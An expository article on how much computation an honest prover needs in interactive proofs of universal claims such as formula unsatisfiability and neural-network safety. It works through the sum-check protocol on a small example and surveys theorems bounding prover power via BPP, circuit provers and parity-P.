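# The computing power an honest prover needs in interactive proofs of universal claims

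## Universal claims and the parties to an interactive proof

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true. The verifier has limited computing power and no reason to trust the prover. But by tossing coins and asking questions that the prover could not foresee, it can check statements that it could never work out alone. The theory dates from 1985, and its early definitions did not address how much computation the prover must do when the statement is true, which matters for any real machine in that role.

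A universal claim states that a checkable property holds for every input in a given set. Two examples are "this neural network never gives an unsafe output when its inputs lie in this range" and "no setting of these 100 switches opens the valve". Any single input is easy to test, but there can be too many to test them all. The 100 switches have 2¹⁰⁰ settings, which is roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros.

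A much smaller universal claim concerns the Boolean formula

(x or y) and (not x) and (not y or z) and (not z)

Each of its three variables is either true (1) or false (0), which gives eight assignments, and the claim is that all eight make the formula false. This is true because the second bracket forces x to be 0, the first then forces y to be 1, the third forces z to be 1, and the fourth forbids that. Logicians call each bracket a clause and call a formula with no satisfying assignment unsatisfiable. UNSAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

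### Short refutations and missing certificates

Complexity theory counts a computation as quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of claims that, when true, have a short certificate of truth that a computer can check quickly. "This road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once" belongs to NP, because the trip itself is the certificate. The class coNP contains the claims that, when false, have a short, quickly checked certificate of falsity. The standard example is "This formula is unsatisfiable", where the certificate is a counterexample, an assignment that makes the formula true. If the last clause of the formula above is deleted, the assignment x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 satisfies the remaining clauses and so proves that the claim is false for the shortened formula.

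A table of all assignments can confirm a true universal claim, but with n variables the table has 2ⁿ rows. The chain of forced values is a shorter proof for the small formula, and many other unsatisfiable formulas also have short refutations. But nobody has found a type of certificate that is short for every unsatisfiable formula.

If every unsatisfiable formula had a short checkable certificate, NP and coNP would be equal. UNSAT is coNP-complete, so a quick procedure translates any claim in coNP into a formula that is unsatisfiable exactly when the claim is true. The certificates would put UNSAT in NP, and the translation would then put every other coNP problem in NP too. Every NP problem would also be in coNP. Swapping the yes and no answers of an NP problem gives a coNP problem, which would then be in NP, and swapping the answers back would put the original problem in coNP. Complexity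 theorists generally believe that the two classes differ, though no one has proved it.

Two further classes concern counting. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of computing how many inputs satisfy a quickly checkable condition, such as how many assignments satisfy a given formula. Parity-P contains the problems of deciding whether such a count is odd. The small formula with all four clauses has no satisfying assignments, so its count is 0, which is even. Deleting the last clause leaves exactly one satisfying assignment, which makes the count odd. An even count does not show that a formula is unsatisfiable, since the count could be 2, for example.

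Anyone who can count the violations of a universal claim can settle it by checking whether the count is zero. But as far as anyone knows, a prover that has to count exactly is doing a much harder job than one that only has to find out whether the claim is true. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time machine can solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy with one question to a #P oracle (an imaginary device that returns exact counts at once). NP and coNP are only the first level of that hierarchy of complexity classes.

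### Safety of a neural network

A ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies max(0, v) to the result, though output nodes often skip this last step. A safety property consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, both described by linear inequalities. The universal claim is that no allowed input leads to an unsafe output. Any allowed input that leads to an unsafe output is a counterexample, and running the network on it once is enough to check it.

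Boolean formulas translate directly into such networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used small building blocks for the purpose: "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "a or b" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), which equals 1 as soon as either input is 1. For the formula above this gives four clause values:

- c₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)
- c₂ = 1 − x
- c₃ = 1 − max(0, y − z)
- c₄ = 1 − z

A final node with output max(0, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − 3) then gives 1 if all four clauses hold and 0 if any fails. The claim that the formula is unsatisfiable is now the claim that a network with three inputs never outputs 1. The four clause values add up to 3 on four of the eight zero-one inputs and to 2 on the other four, so the output is 0 on all eight.

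Fractional inputs do not help an attacker here either. The amounts subtracted from the maximum sum of 4 are max(0, 1 − x − y), x, max(0, y − z) and z. Their total is at least (1 − x − y) + x + (y − z) + z = 1, so the sum can never exceed 3. This calculation is a short certificate of safety for this particular network, and it exists because the clauses happen to form a chain, which also made the formula easy.

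For networks in general, finding an allowed input with an unsafe output is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Proving safety is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete, like UNSAT. Katz and colleagues claimed the NP-completeness result, but both halves of their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

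The gap in the first half concerns whether a short counterexample always exists. Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate, but inputs are real numbers, and they gave no reason why some violating input should have a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list recording which ReLU nodes are active (passing their value on) and which are inactive (giving 0). Once that list is fixed, every node is a linear function, so finding a violating input becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also derives the missing bound. Whenever a violating input exists, one exists whose written length is polynomial in the size of the network and its specification, so an unsafe network always has a counterexample that someone can write down and check.

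The other half had to rule out fractional inputs, which don't represent truth values. Katz and colleagues attached to each input x the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, not only the values near 0 or 1, as they believed; x = 2ε, for instance, gives 0. Sälzer and Lange replaced the expression with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

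They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output and, in another construction, for networks whose weights and constants take only zero, one positive number and one negative number as values. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU nodes, because n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity to check. If the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed bound, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that a given trained network is hard to verify, and verification tools do decide the question for some real networks.

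Counting the unsafe inputs is harder still. Over real inputs the count is usually either zero or infinite, so Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, counted points on a grid laid over the input region. Their toy network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and it violates its property at 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points when the spacing is 0.01. They proved that the general problem is #P-complete. The counting version of an NP-complete problem is not automatically #P-complete, so their proof uses the translation from formulas to networks, which matches satisfying assignments one to one with violating inputs when inputs are restricted to 0 and 1.

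Counting unsafe inputs is also harder in practice than deciding whether one exists. Marzari and colleagues ran tests on ACAS Xu, a set of prototype neural networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. For three of these networks, a standard verification tool found an unsafe input in about eight seconds, while an exact counter had produced no answer after 24 hours. Their randomized method estimated the true share of violations to within a few percentage points in roughly four hours per network. When a network is safe, the count is zero, so a proof of safety also establishes the count. Even then, the sum-check protocol, the standard interactive proof for such claims, requires the prover to compute other sums whose values do not follow from the truth of the claim.

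### The prover and the verifier

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced interactive proofs. The verifier questions the prover instead of reading a finished proof, and may, with very small probability, accept a false statement or fail to accept a true one.

In the definition now in common use, the verifier is a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that accepts or rejects at the end of the conversation. Completeness requires that if the claim is true, the honest prover, which follows the protocol, makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that if the claim is false, no prover makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3. The exact fractions hardly matter, because the parties can repeat the conversation and take the majority outcome, which quickly shrinks both errors.

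A certificate for an NP claim is an interactive proof with one message and no coin tosses. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that with coin tosses and many rounds, interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. UNSAT is such a problem, since a computer can try all assignments one at a time and reuse the same memory. So every true universal claim of the coNP kind has an interactive proof, even though it may have no short certificate.

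The definition sets no limit on how long the prover may compute, for good reasons. For soundness, a guarantee that holds against a cheating prover with unlimited power is the strongest available, and it requires no assumptions about an adversary's hardware. For completeness, the prover needs some advantage over the verifier, either computing power or extra information, or the verifier could settle the claim alone. Granting unlimited power was the simplest way to find out which claims a weak verifier can check in principle. The founding papers also had a different aim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of the statement. Their example was showing a round trip through a graph, which proves that such a trip exists but also reveals the route.

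### Three running times

When a physical machine plays the prover, three running times need separate names. The verifier's running time is polynomial by definition. The honest prover's running time is the time it takes to follow the protocol on a true claim. The third is the running time of the best algorithm for deciding the claim, with no verifier to convince. It is easy to confuse them, for instance by calling a protocol efficient because its verifier is fast.

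The honest prover cannot be much faster than the best randomized decision algorithm. Suppose that it were. Then anyone could decide the claim by running both parties on one machine and watching the verdict. On a true claim, completeness makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. On a false one, the honest prover's program is just one more prover, so soundness caps the probability at 1/3, and a few repetitions tell the two cases apart. The whole procedure costs little more than the prover's own time plus the verifier's. (The argument assumes that the prover starts with nothing except the claim. Someone who designed a road map around a round trip can prove that the trip exists without searching for it.)

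There is no such limit in the other direction, and an honest prover may do far more work than a machine that only computes the answer. For example, the small formula can be extended to a chain of 100 variables, in which each clause forces the next value until the last clause contradicts it. A solver that follows the chain needs on the order of 100 steps, while a prover that sums a quantity over all assignments, one by one, must add 2¹⁰⁰ terms. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), the sum-check protocol needs more than polynomial time from an honest prover when the parties apply it to computations in general.

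Later work made the prover's time part of the definition. Goldreich's *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2018) surveys proof systems in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time, little more than it takes to read the input. Because one machine can run both parties, such a system can exist only for problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time. UNSAT is not known to be one of these problems, and if it were, every problem in NP and coNP would be too.

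## The sum-check protocol and the work it gives the honest prover

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), presented at a conference in 1990, proved that UNSAT and #P counts have interactive proofs. Few researchers had expected this of UNSAT until the end of 1989. The paper's technique led to what is now called the sum-check protocol, and the honest prover does exponential work because of the sums in it.

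### The expectation in 1989

Theorists already knew of interactive proofs for a few claims without known short certificates, such as the claim that two graphs are not relabelled copies of each other. But Lund and colleagues recall that most theorists believed interactive proofs covered little more than NP and that coNP-complete problems had no such proofs.

Two results gave some evidence for this belief. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos had shown that if every coNP claim had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which theorists think unlikely. Their result did not cover proofs whose number of rounds grows with the input. For these, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle and shown that, when every machine may consult it, some coNP claims have no interactive proof of any length. The standard proof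 techniques of the time worked no matter which oracle the machines could consult, so they could not prove that all coNP claims have interactive proofs.

*E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (Babai, 1990) describes how these results came within about a month. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan told a few colleagues by e-mail that several provers who cannot talk to each other could convince a verifier of the permanent of a matrix. On 11 December a group in Chicago that included Fortnow found a way to do it with one prover, which they announced two days later. On 26 December Adi Shamir announced his theorem on PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

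The permanent of a matrix is its determinant without the minus signs. It is the sum of the products obtained by picking one entry from each row and each column in every possible way. Computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is #P-complete. A verifier can expand the permanent of an N × N matrix along its first row into N smaller permanents, but this replaces one claim with N claims. Lund and colleagues found a way to merge two claims into one. Suppose the prover claims that matrices C and D have permanents c and d. The verifier asks for the polynomial f(x) = per(C + x(D − C)) and checks that it gives c at x = 0 and d at x = 1. It then picks a random number a, and the prover only has to justify the value f(a). If c or d was wrong, the polynomial the prover sent must be wrong too, and a wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at very few points. So a false claim almost always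 leads to another false claim about a smaller matrix, until the matrix has a single entry and the verifier can see the error.

Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, then applied the same idea directly to Boolean formulas, without the detour through matrices.

### Arithmetization

Arithmetization rewrites a formula as a polynomial that agrees with it on inputs of zeros and ones. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* gives the usual rules: "not x" becomes 1 − x, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The formula from the previous section,

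(x or y) and (not x) and (not y or z) and (not z)

turns into

P(x, y, z) = (1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)) · (1 − x) · (1 − y(1 − z)) · (1 − z)

On zero-one inputs, each factor is 1 if its clause holds and 0 otherwise, so P is 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on the rest. The sum of P over all eight assignments is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, and the universal claim "this formula is unsatisfiable" becomes the claim that the sum is 0.

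The translation into ReLU networks also turned clauses into arithmetic, but it used max(0, v), which is not a polynomial. The protocol needs polynomials because they also have values at inputs other than 0 and 1, such as x = 5, and because two different low-degree polynomials differ at nearly every point of a large enough range. This holds even for the polynomials of two formulas that differ on only one of 2ⁿ assignments, a difference that a verifier testing random assignments would almost never find.

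Both parties calculate modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p, so that the numbers stay short. The prime must be larger than any possible count, since otherwise a formula with exactly p satisfying assignments would seem to have none. With n variables, any prime above 2ⁿ is large enough. The example has at most eight satisfying assignments, so p = 101 works.

Jonathan Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011) uses a simpler rule that turns "or" into addition, which is enough for showing unsatisfiability. The example then becomes (x + y)(1 − x)(1 − y + z)(1 − z), which has total degree 4, compared with 6 for P. This polynomial is positive on satisfying assignments and 0 on the others, but its sum is no longer the number of satisfying assignments, so counting them requires the first set of rules. With the simpler rule, the prime must exceed 2ⁿ · 3ᵐ for m clauses of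 three literals (variables or their negations).

### The protocol on the small formula

The protocol removes one variable from the sum in each round. Each round starts with a claimed value for the sum over the remaining variables. The prover leaves the next variable free, sums over the values 0 and 1 for every variable after it, and sends the resulting polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed value. It then picks a random number r between 0 and p − 1, substitutes r for the free variable, and takes the polynomial's value at r as the new claim. After the last round no sum remains, and the verifier evaluates P once at the point given by its random numbers.

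In the example, the prover first claims that the sum is 0. Its first message is the sum of P(X, y, z) over the four settings of y and z. The terms with z = 1 are zero because they contain the factor 1 − z, and the term with y = 1 and z = 0 is zero because it contains the factor 1 − y(1 − z). The remaining term, with y = z = 0, is X(1 − X). The table shows the whole run, modulo 101, with the random challenges 5, 7 and 2.

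| Round | Honest prover's message | Verifier's check | Challenge | New claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X(1 − X) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 | −20 = 81 |
| 2 | −4(5 − 4Y)(1 − Y) | 81 + 0 = 81 | 7 | −552 = 54 |
| 3 | 92(7Z − 6)(1 − Z) | 54 + 0 = 54 | 2 | −736 = 72 |

For the final check, the verifier puts x = 5, y = 7 and z = 2 into the four factors of P. The factors equal −23, −4, 8 and −1, and their product is −736, or 72 modulo 101. This matches the last claimed value, so the verifier accepts.

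The verifier never adds more than two values at a time, and it evaluates P only once, clause by clause. With n variables, the protocol has n rounds and the verifier reads n short polynomials. An honest prover with a true claim passes every check, so completeness holds with probability 1.

### A cheating prover's chances

Without the clause (not z), the formula has one satisfying assignment, x = 0, y = 1, z = 1. The polynomial loses its last factor, and its true sum is 1. Suppose a cheating prover still claims 0.

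The correct first message is now (1 − X)(1 + 2X), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. If the prover sends it, the verifier rejects at once because this sum does not match the claimed 0. So the prover has to send another polynomial, such as X(1 − X) as before, which passes the check. The correct polynomial minus this one is 1 − X², which is 0 modulo 101 only for X = 1 and X = 100. If the verifier picks one of these two numbers, the two polynomials agree there, and the prover can be honest from then on. For the other 99 challenges, the prover still has a false claim to defend. For example, the challenge 5 commits it to the value 81, while the true value is 57.

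The prover must send its polynomial before it learns the challenge. If it knew that the challenge would be 5, it could easily send a wrong polynomial that passes the check and has the correct value at 5.

A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so in each round a cheater has at most as many lucky challenges as the polynomial's degree in that round's variable. The shortened polynomial has degree 2 in x, 2 in y and 1 in z, so a cheater succeeds with probability at most (2 + 2 + 1)/101, or just under 5%. If none of the challenges is lucky, the last claimed value is wrong, and the verifier detects the error when it evaluates the polynomial itself.

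In general the bound is the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable, divided by p. For a formula made of clauses, this sum is at most the total number of literals, so m clauses of three literals give at most 3m/p. Jonathan Katz derives the looser bound 3mn/p because he lets every message have the full degree of the polynomial, but the difference hardly matters, since a large enough prime makes either bound tiny. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the cheater in the example succeeds with probability about 2 in 10¹⁸.

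When the degree is at most d in each of n variables, the bound is nd/p. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (Jauregui and Miyamoto, 2026) has this term in its soundness error. The paper uses the protocol for another universal claim, that every assignment of k colours to the nodes of a network gives at least two neighbours the same colour.

The sum-check protocol is sound however much computing power a cheating prover has, because soundness depends only on the number of roots a polynomial can have and on challenges that the prover cannot predict.

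### Counting the honest prover's work

In round i the honest prover sums over all zero-one settings of the n − i variables that come later, so it handles 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ assignments. Over all rounds that makes

2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + … + 2 + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

assignments, and the first round alone takes half of them. A message of degree d is fixed by its values at d + 1 points, so the prover evaluates P a few times for each assignment. In the example it handles 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 assignments at three points each, which makes 21 evaluations. The full truth table has only eight rows. So this prover does more work than someone who checks the universal claim by brute force, and the excess pays for convincing a verifier who does not have time to read the table.

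A prover that works out every clause again for every term repeats much of its work from round to round. It can avoid this by storing tables. In the example, it can group the clauses so that no two clauses in a group share a variable:

- A = (1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)) · (1 − z)
- B = (1 − x) · (1 − y(1 − z))

P = A · B, where A and B are each linear in every variable. The prover first tabulates A and B at the eight points where every variable is 0 or 1. After receiving the challenge x = 5, it replaces each pair of entries that differ only in x with one entry, −4 times the entry for x = 0 plus 5 times the entry for x = 1. This works because a linear function's values at 0 and 1 determine its value at 5. For y = z = 0, the entries of A are 0 and 1, which give 5, and those of B are 1 and 0, which give −4. Their product is −20, or 81 modulo 101, the same value as in the run above. Each table now has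 four entries, and each later round halves that number again.

If the prover keeps tables, it can update an entry with a couple of multiplications, however long the formula is, and each table needs fewer than 2ⁿ updates in total. But the prover has to store 2ⁿ numbers per table at the start. Recomputing everything instead takes very little memory but more time. The sums have the same number of terms either way.

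The table below assumes a machine that processes a billion terms per second and stores each table entry in eight bytes.

| Binary inputs | Assignments | Time for one pass | Memory for one table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 9.2 billion gigabytes |
| 784 | about 10²³⁶ | 3 × 10²¹⁹ years | 8 × 10²²⁷ gigabytes |

An ordinary computer can do the honest prover's work for 30 inputs. For 60 inputs, a million such machines could share the work and finish a pass in about twenty minutes if they recompute terms instead of storing them. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 binary inputs, and no amount of hardware would be enough for the prover. The verifier's 784 rounds with short polynomials would still take a computer very little time.

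### Formulas that are easy to refute

A prover with a short refutation knows that the opening sum is 0, but the messages that follow depend on other sums. For any unsatisfiable formula, the first message is 0 at X = 0 and at X = 1, because neither value of x extends to a satisfying assignment. In the example, where the degree in x is 2, the first message must therefore be c · X(1 − X) for some number c. The truth of the claim does not determine c. Here c is the number of settings of y and z that satisfy all the clauses without x and make the two clauses with x contradict each other. Only y = 0, z = 0 does this, so c = 1.

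So the first message contains a count, even though the claim itself is only that another count is zero. And the count can be as hard as any in #P, even when the formula is trivial to refute. Take any formula F that does not mention x, and consider

x and (not x) and F

The first two clauses contradict each other, so the formula is unsatisfiable whatever F is. Its polynomial is x(1 − x) times the polynomial of F. If x comes first in the variable order, the honest prover's first message is N · X(1 − X), where N is the number of satisfying assignments of F. Because the prime is larger than 2ⁿ, anyone can compute N exactly from this message. A fast honest prover for all formulas of this kind would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

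The two parties could agree to remove unnecessary clauses before they start, which in this family would mean deleting F, but finding a small contradictory set of clauses inside a large formula is hard in general. Other easy formulas have a structure that helps with the sums. In the chain of 100 variables, each clause links only neighbouring variables, so a prover that sums out one variable at a time needs few steps. Some implemented provers exploit this kind of structure. The savings depend on how easily the sums can be organized, and a short refutation does not guarantee them.

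### Shamir's extension to PSPACE

Some claims alternate between "for every" and "there is", for example "for every move of the opponent there is a reply such that, for every next move, …". Deciding whether such a quantified Boolean formula is true is PSPACE-complete. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that all true claims of this kind have interactive proofs. Plain universal claims don't need this extension, but it covers claims such as "for every fault there is a setting of the controls that keeps the valve closed".

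"There is" still becomes a sum over 0 and 1, and "for every" becomes a product of the values at 0 and 1. The formula is true exactly when the resulting number is not zero. But each product can double the degree in the variables that are still free, so after 40 "for every" quantifiers a message could have about a trillion coefficients, too many for the verifier to read. As Babai explains, Shamir avoided this by renaming the variables after each "for every", so that no variable passes through more than two such products. This keeps the degrees small, and the length of the rewritten formula is at most about the square of the original length. The final number can also be around 2 to the power 2ⁿ, so the prover begins by announcing a prime of moderate size that does not divide it, and both parties calculate modulo that prime.

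No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. For any verifier, a machine can find the prover's best replies by exploring all possible conversations one after another, reusing the same memory for each. Together with Shamir's theorem, this gives IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

*Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the honest prover's time in the original theorem as 2^Ω(S log S) for a computation that uses S bits of memory, where Ω(S log S) means at least some constant times S log S. A machine with S bits of memory has only 2^S memory states, so a computation that halts cannot take many more steps than that. With S = 100, and with the unknown constant set to 1 for illustration, the slowest such computation takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps and the prover takes 2⁶⁶⁴. Even when a computation uses a lot of memory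 but finishes quickly, the prover's time is exponential in the memory. Chen and colleagues call these proof systems "completely impractical" for this reason. Their own protocol, from June 2026, reduces the prover's time to a polynomial in the computation's time for part of PSPACE.

The definition of an interactive proof sets no limit on the prover's running time, so completeness requires only that a convincing strategy exist. Lund and colleagues define a prover as an arbitrary function from earlier messages to replies, and according to *Interactive proofs* this function need not be computable. The honest sum-check prover is a short program, but with 784 inputs it would in practice never finish computing its first message. The theorem therefore shows that every true universal claim in coNP has a convincing prover, but not that anyone can build one that runs in a reasonable time.

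Lund and colleagues also noted that if a polynomial-size circuit could compute the permanent, the prover could send it to the verifier, who would use it to play both parts alone. Nobody knows of such a circuit. They ended their paper by asking whether UNSAT has an interactive proof in which the prover only has to decide whether formulas are satisfiable, without counting anything.

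## Theorems on how weak an honest prover can be

Nobody knows exactly how much computing power an honest prover for UNSAT needs, but theorems give lower and upper bounds. Polynomial time is not enough unless every problem in NP and coNP can be solved efficiently. A prover that can tell whether a formula has an odd or even number of satisfying assignments is strong enough. The prover that Lund and colleagues asked about can only decide whether formulas are satisfiable, and its power lies between these bounds.

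### Provers that run in polynomial time

BPP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can decide with error probability at most 1/3 on every input. If UNSAT had a polynomial-time honest prover, it would be in BPP, because a single algorithm could decide it by running the prover and the verifier, as the first section explained.

The rest of coNP and all of NP would then also be in BPP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to BPP. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 17*, calls it unlikely that BPP contains even NP, and most complexity theorists would agree.

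This reasoning requires soundness against only one cheating prover, the honest prover's own program run on a false claim. Because that program is efficient, the reasoning also applies to interactive arguments, which are sound only against cheaters with limited computing power. As Goldreich points out, interactive arguments too can have a polynomial-time honest prover only for problems in BPP.

### Provers that are fixed circuits

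A trained neural network does not quite fit this argument, because running both parties on one machine requires the prover's program, and there may be no quick way to find the right weights. A better model is a family of circuits, one for each claim length n. Each circuit has size polynomial in n, takes the claim and the conversation so far as input, and outputs the next message. Finding the circuits may have taken any amount of computation. A network that works in many small steps also fits, as long as the number of steps is polynomial in n, because a larger circuit can carry out all of them in sequence.

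Lund and colleagues' remark about sending the verifier a circuit for the permanent applies to all such provers. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* (Arvind, Köbler and Schuler, 1994) states it in terms of the class MA, in which an all-powerful prover, Merlin, sends one message to a randomized verifier, Arthur, who then decides alone. If polynomial-size circuits can act as honest provers for UNSAT, Merlin can send Arthur the circuit for the formula's length, and Arthur can run the original protocol against it himself. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the right circuit makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3. If it is satisfiable, any circuit Merlin sends acts as a cheating prover in the original protocol, so Arthur accepts with probability at most 1/3. UNSAT, and therefore all of coNP, would then be in MA.

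The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, in four steps:

1. The second level of the hierarchy contains claims of the form "there is an x such that for every y, R(x, y) holds", where R is quick to check. Once x is fixed, the rest is a universal claim in coNP. Merlin can send x together with the circuit that proves this universal claim, so MA contains all claims of this form.
2. Arthur can toss his coins before Merlin speaks. Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapses the Exponential Hierarchy*, give the calculation. If Merlin's message has at most l bits, Arthur repeats his test until its error is at most 1/2ˡ⁺³. There are fewer than 2ˡ⁺¹ possible messages, so for a false claim at most a quarter of the coin sequences allow any message to succeed.
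3. Proofs in which Arthur moves first and Merlin replies once form the class AM. László Babai and Shlomo Moran showed that every problem in AM can be written in the form "for every u there is a v such that …".
4. So every "there is, for every" claim would also have a "for every, there is" form. Longer chains of alternating quantifiers then shrink one step at a time, and the hierarchy collapses to its second level. By step 1 that level lies inside MA, so the hierarchy would even collapse to MA.

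So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no sequence of networks whose size grows polynomially can prove every true UNSAT claim, however long the networks are trained. The theorem does not restrict a single network that handles formulas up to some fixed length.

Circuit provers are still useful for some problems. If a problem in NP has only polynomially many true claims of each length, a circuit can store a certificate for each. Arvind and colleagues use this to argue that circuit provers can convince a verifier of claims outside BPP, unless an unlikely relation between exponential-time classes holds. They also proved that a prover consisting of a fast program and c · log n bits of stored information doesn't help, because the verifier can try all of the about nᶜ possible values of those bits itself.

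### Provers that can tell odd from even

The sum-check prover computes exact sums and therefore needs the power of #P. Arvind and colleagues pointed out that parity-P is enough for all of coNP, which was the best bound they knew. Their proof uses Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani's method for turning a satisfiable formula into one with exactly one satisfying assignment, and Babai and Fortnow's interactive proof for parities.

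A formula with two satisfying assignments has an even count, just like an unsatisfiable one. To tell them apart, the verifier adds random constraints to the formula. For each constraint, it includes each variable with probability 1/2, picks a random bit b, and requires the included variables to add up to b modulo 2. For example, the first two clauses of the small formula, (x or y) and (not x), have two satisfying assignments in the variables x, y and z. Both have x = 0 and y = 1, so they differ only in z. If a constraint includes z, exactly one of them satisfies it, whatever b is, and otherwise both do or neither does. So one constraint makes the count odd with probability 1/2. An unsatisfiable formula keeps a count of zero under any constraints.

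Each constraint generally removes about half of the satisfying assignments, so about log₂ N constraints reduce N assignments to roughly one. The verifier does not know N, so it tries every number of constraints k from 2 to n + 1. One of these values satisfies 2ᵏ⁻² ≤ N ≤ 2ᵏ⁻¹, so the expected number of survivors, s = N/2ᵏ, is between 1/4 and 1/2. Because any two assignments survive independently, the probability of exactly one survivor is at least s − s² ≥ 3/16.

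If the verifier picked a single k at random, it would succeed less often as formulas grow. Chang and Rohatgi discuss this weakness of the original reduction in *On Unique Satisfiability and Randomized Reductions*. Repetition removes this weakness here. If the verifier makes 25 batches of n formulas each, the probability that a satisfiable formula produces no odd count is at most (13/16)²⁵, which is less than 1%. The verifier then asks the prover to show that all 25n counts are even. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, all these claims are true. Otherwise at least one is almost certainly false, and the prover cannot defend it.

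To prove that a count is even, the two parties run the sum-check protocol in a field of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. When they add up the formula's polynomial over all assignments, the ones cancel in pairs, so the sum is 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd count. If the field contained only 0 and 1, the verifier would have only two possible challenges, and a cheater would often get a lucky one. The parties therefore use a larger field, such as the one with 2⁶⁴ elements. Each element is a string of 64 bits, and elements are added bit by bit without carrying. A random constraint that picks x and z, and requires x + z = b, becomes the factor 1 + x + z + b, which is 1 when the constraint holds and 0 when it fails.

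In each round the honest prover has to add up exponentially many of these 64-bit strings, each of which it can compute quickly. Because there are no carries, each bit of the sum depends only on the bits in its own column. With four bits instead of 64, the strings 0110, 0011 and 0111 add up to 0010, because only the third column contains an odd number of ones. So to find each bit of the sum, the prover has to decide whether the number of assignments with some property is odd, which is a parity-P question. A message of degree d takes 64(d + 1) such questions. With arithmetic modulo a large prime, carries would make each bit depend on other columns too, and the bits would no longer be parities.

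For the formulas "x and (not x) and F" from the previous section, the honest prover's first message in characteristic 2 depends only on whether F has an odd number of satisfying assignments, not on the exact number. But F can be any formula, so this prover too must solve a problem that may be much harder than deciding the claim it is proving.

Toda's theorem suggests how much harder parity-P problems are. The first section used the theorem to reduce any problem in the polynomial hierarchy to one #P question. An intermediate step in its proof shows that a randomized polynomial-time machine with a parity-P oracle can solve any problem in the hierarchy. So the parity prover could also decide claims with any fixed number of alternating quantifiers, such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z". If parity-P belonged to some level of the hierarchy, the hierarchy would collapse. Arvind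 and colleagues add that the problems that have interactive proofs with provers that have a parity-P oracle are exactly those that a randomized polynomial-time machine can decide with the same oracle.

Valiant and Vazirani's reduction also suggests that a polynomial-time prover could not handle even formulas known to have at most one satisfying assignment. *The Needs of the Many vs The Needs of the One* notes that a polynomial-time algorithm for these formulas would solve the satisfiability problem, SAT, in randomized polynomial time. A polynomial-time prover for them would do the same, since anyone could use it as a decision algorithm.

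Arvind and colleagues left open whether a prover from within the polynomial hierarchy could replace the parity prover. A positive answer would strengthen Richard Karp and Richard Lipton's theorem that the hierarchy collapses to its second level if SAT has polynomial-size circuits. The hierarchy would then collapse to MA, because such circuits would give small circuits for every problem in the hierarchy, including the prover's task.

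The question still appears to be open. Proving that no such prover exists would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time without coin tosses. If P equalled NP, the verifier could decide UNSAT without a prover.

### Proving may be harder than deciding

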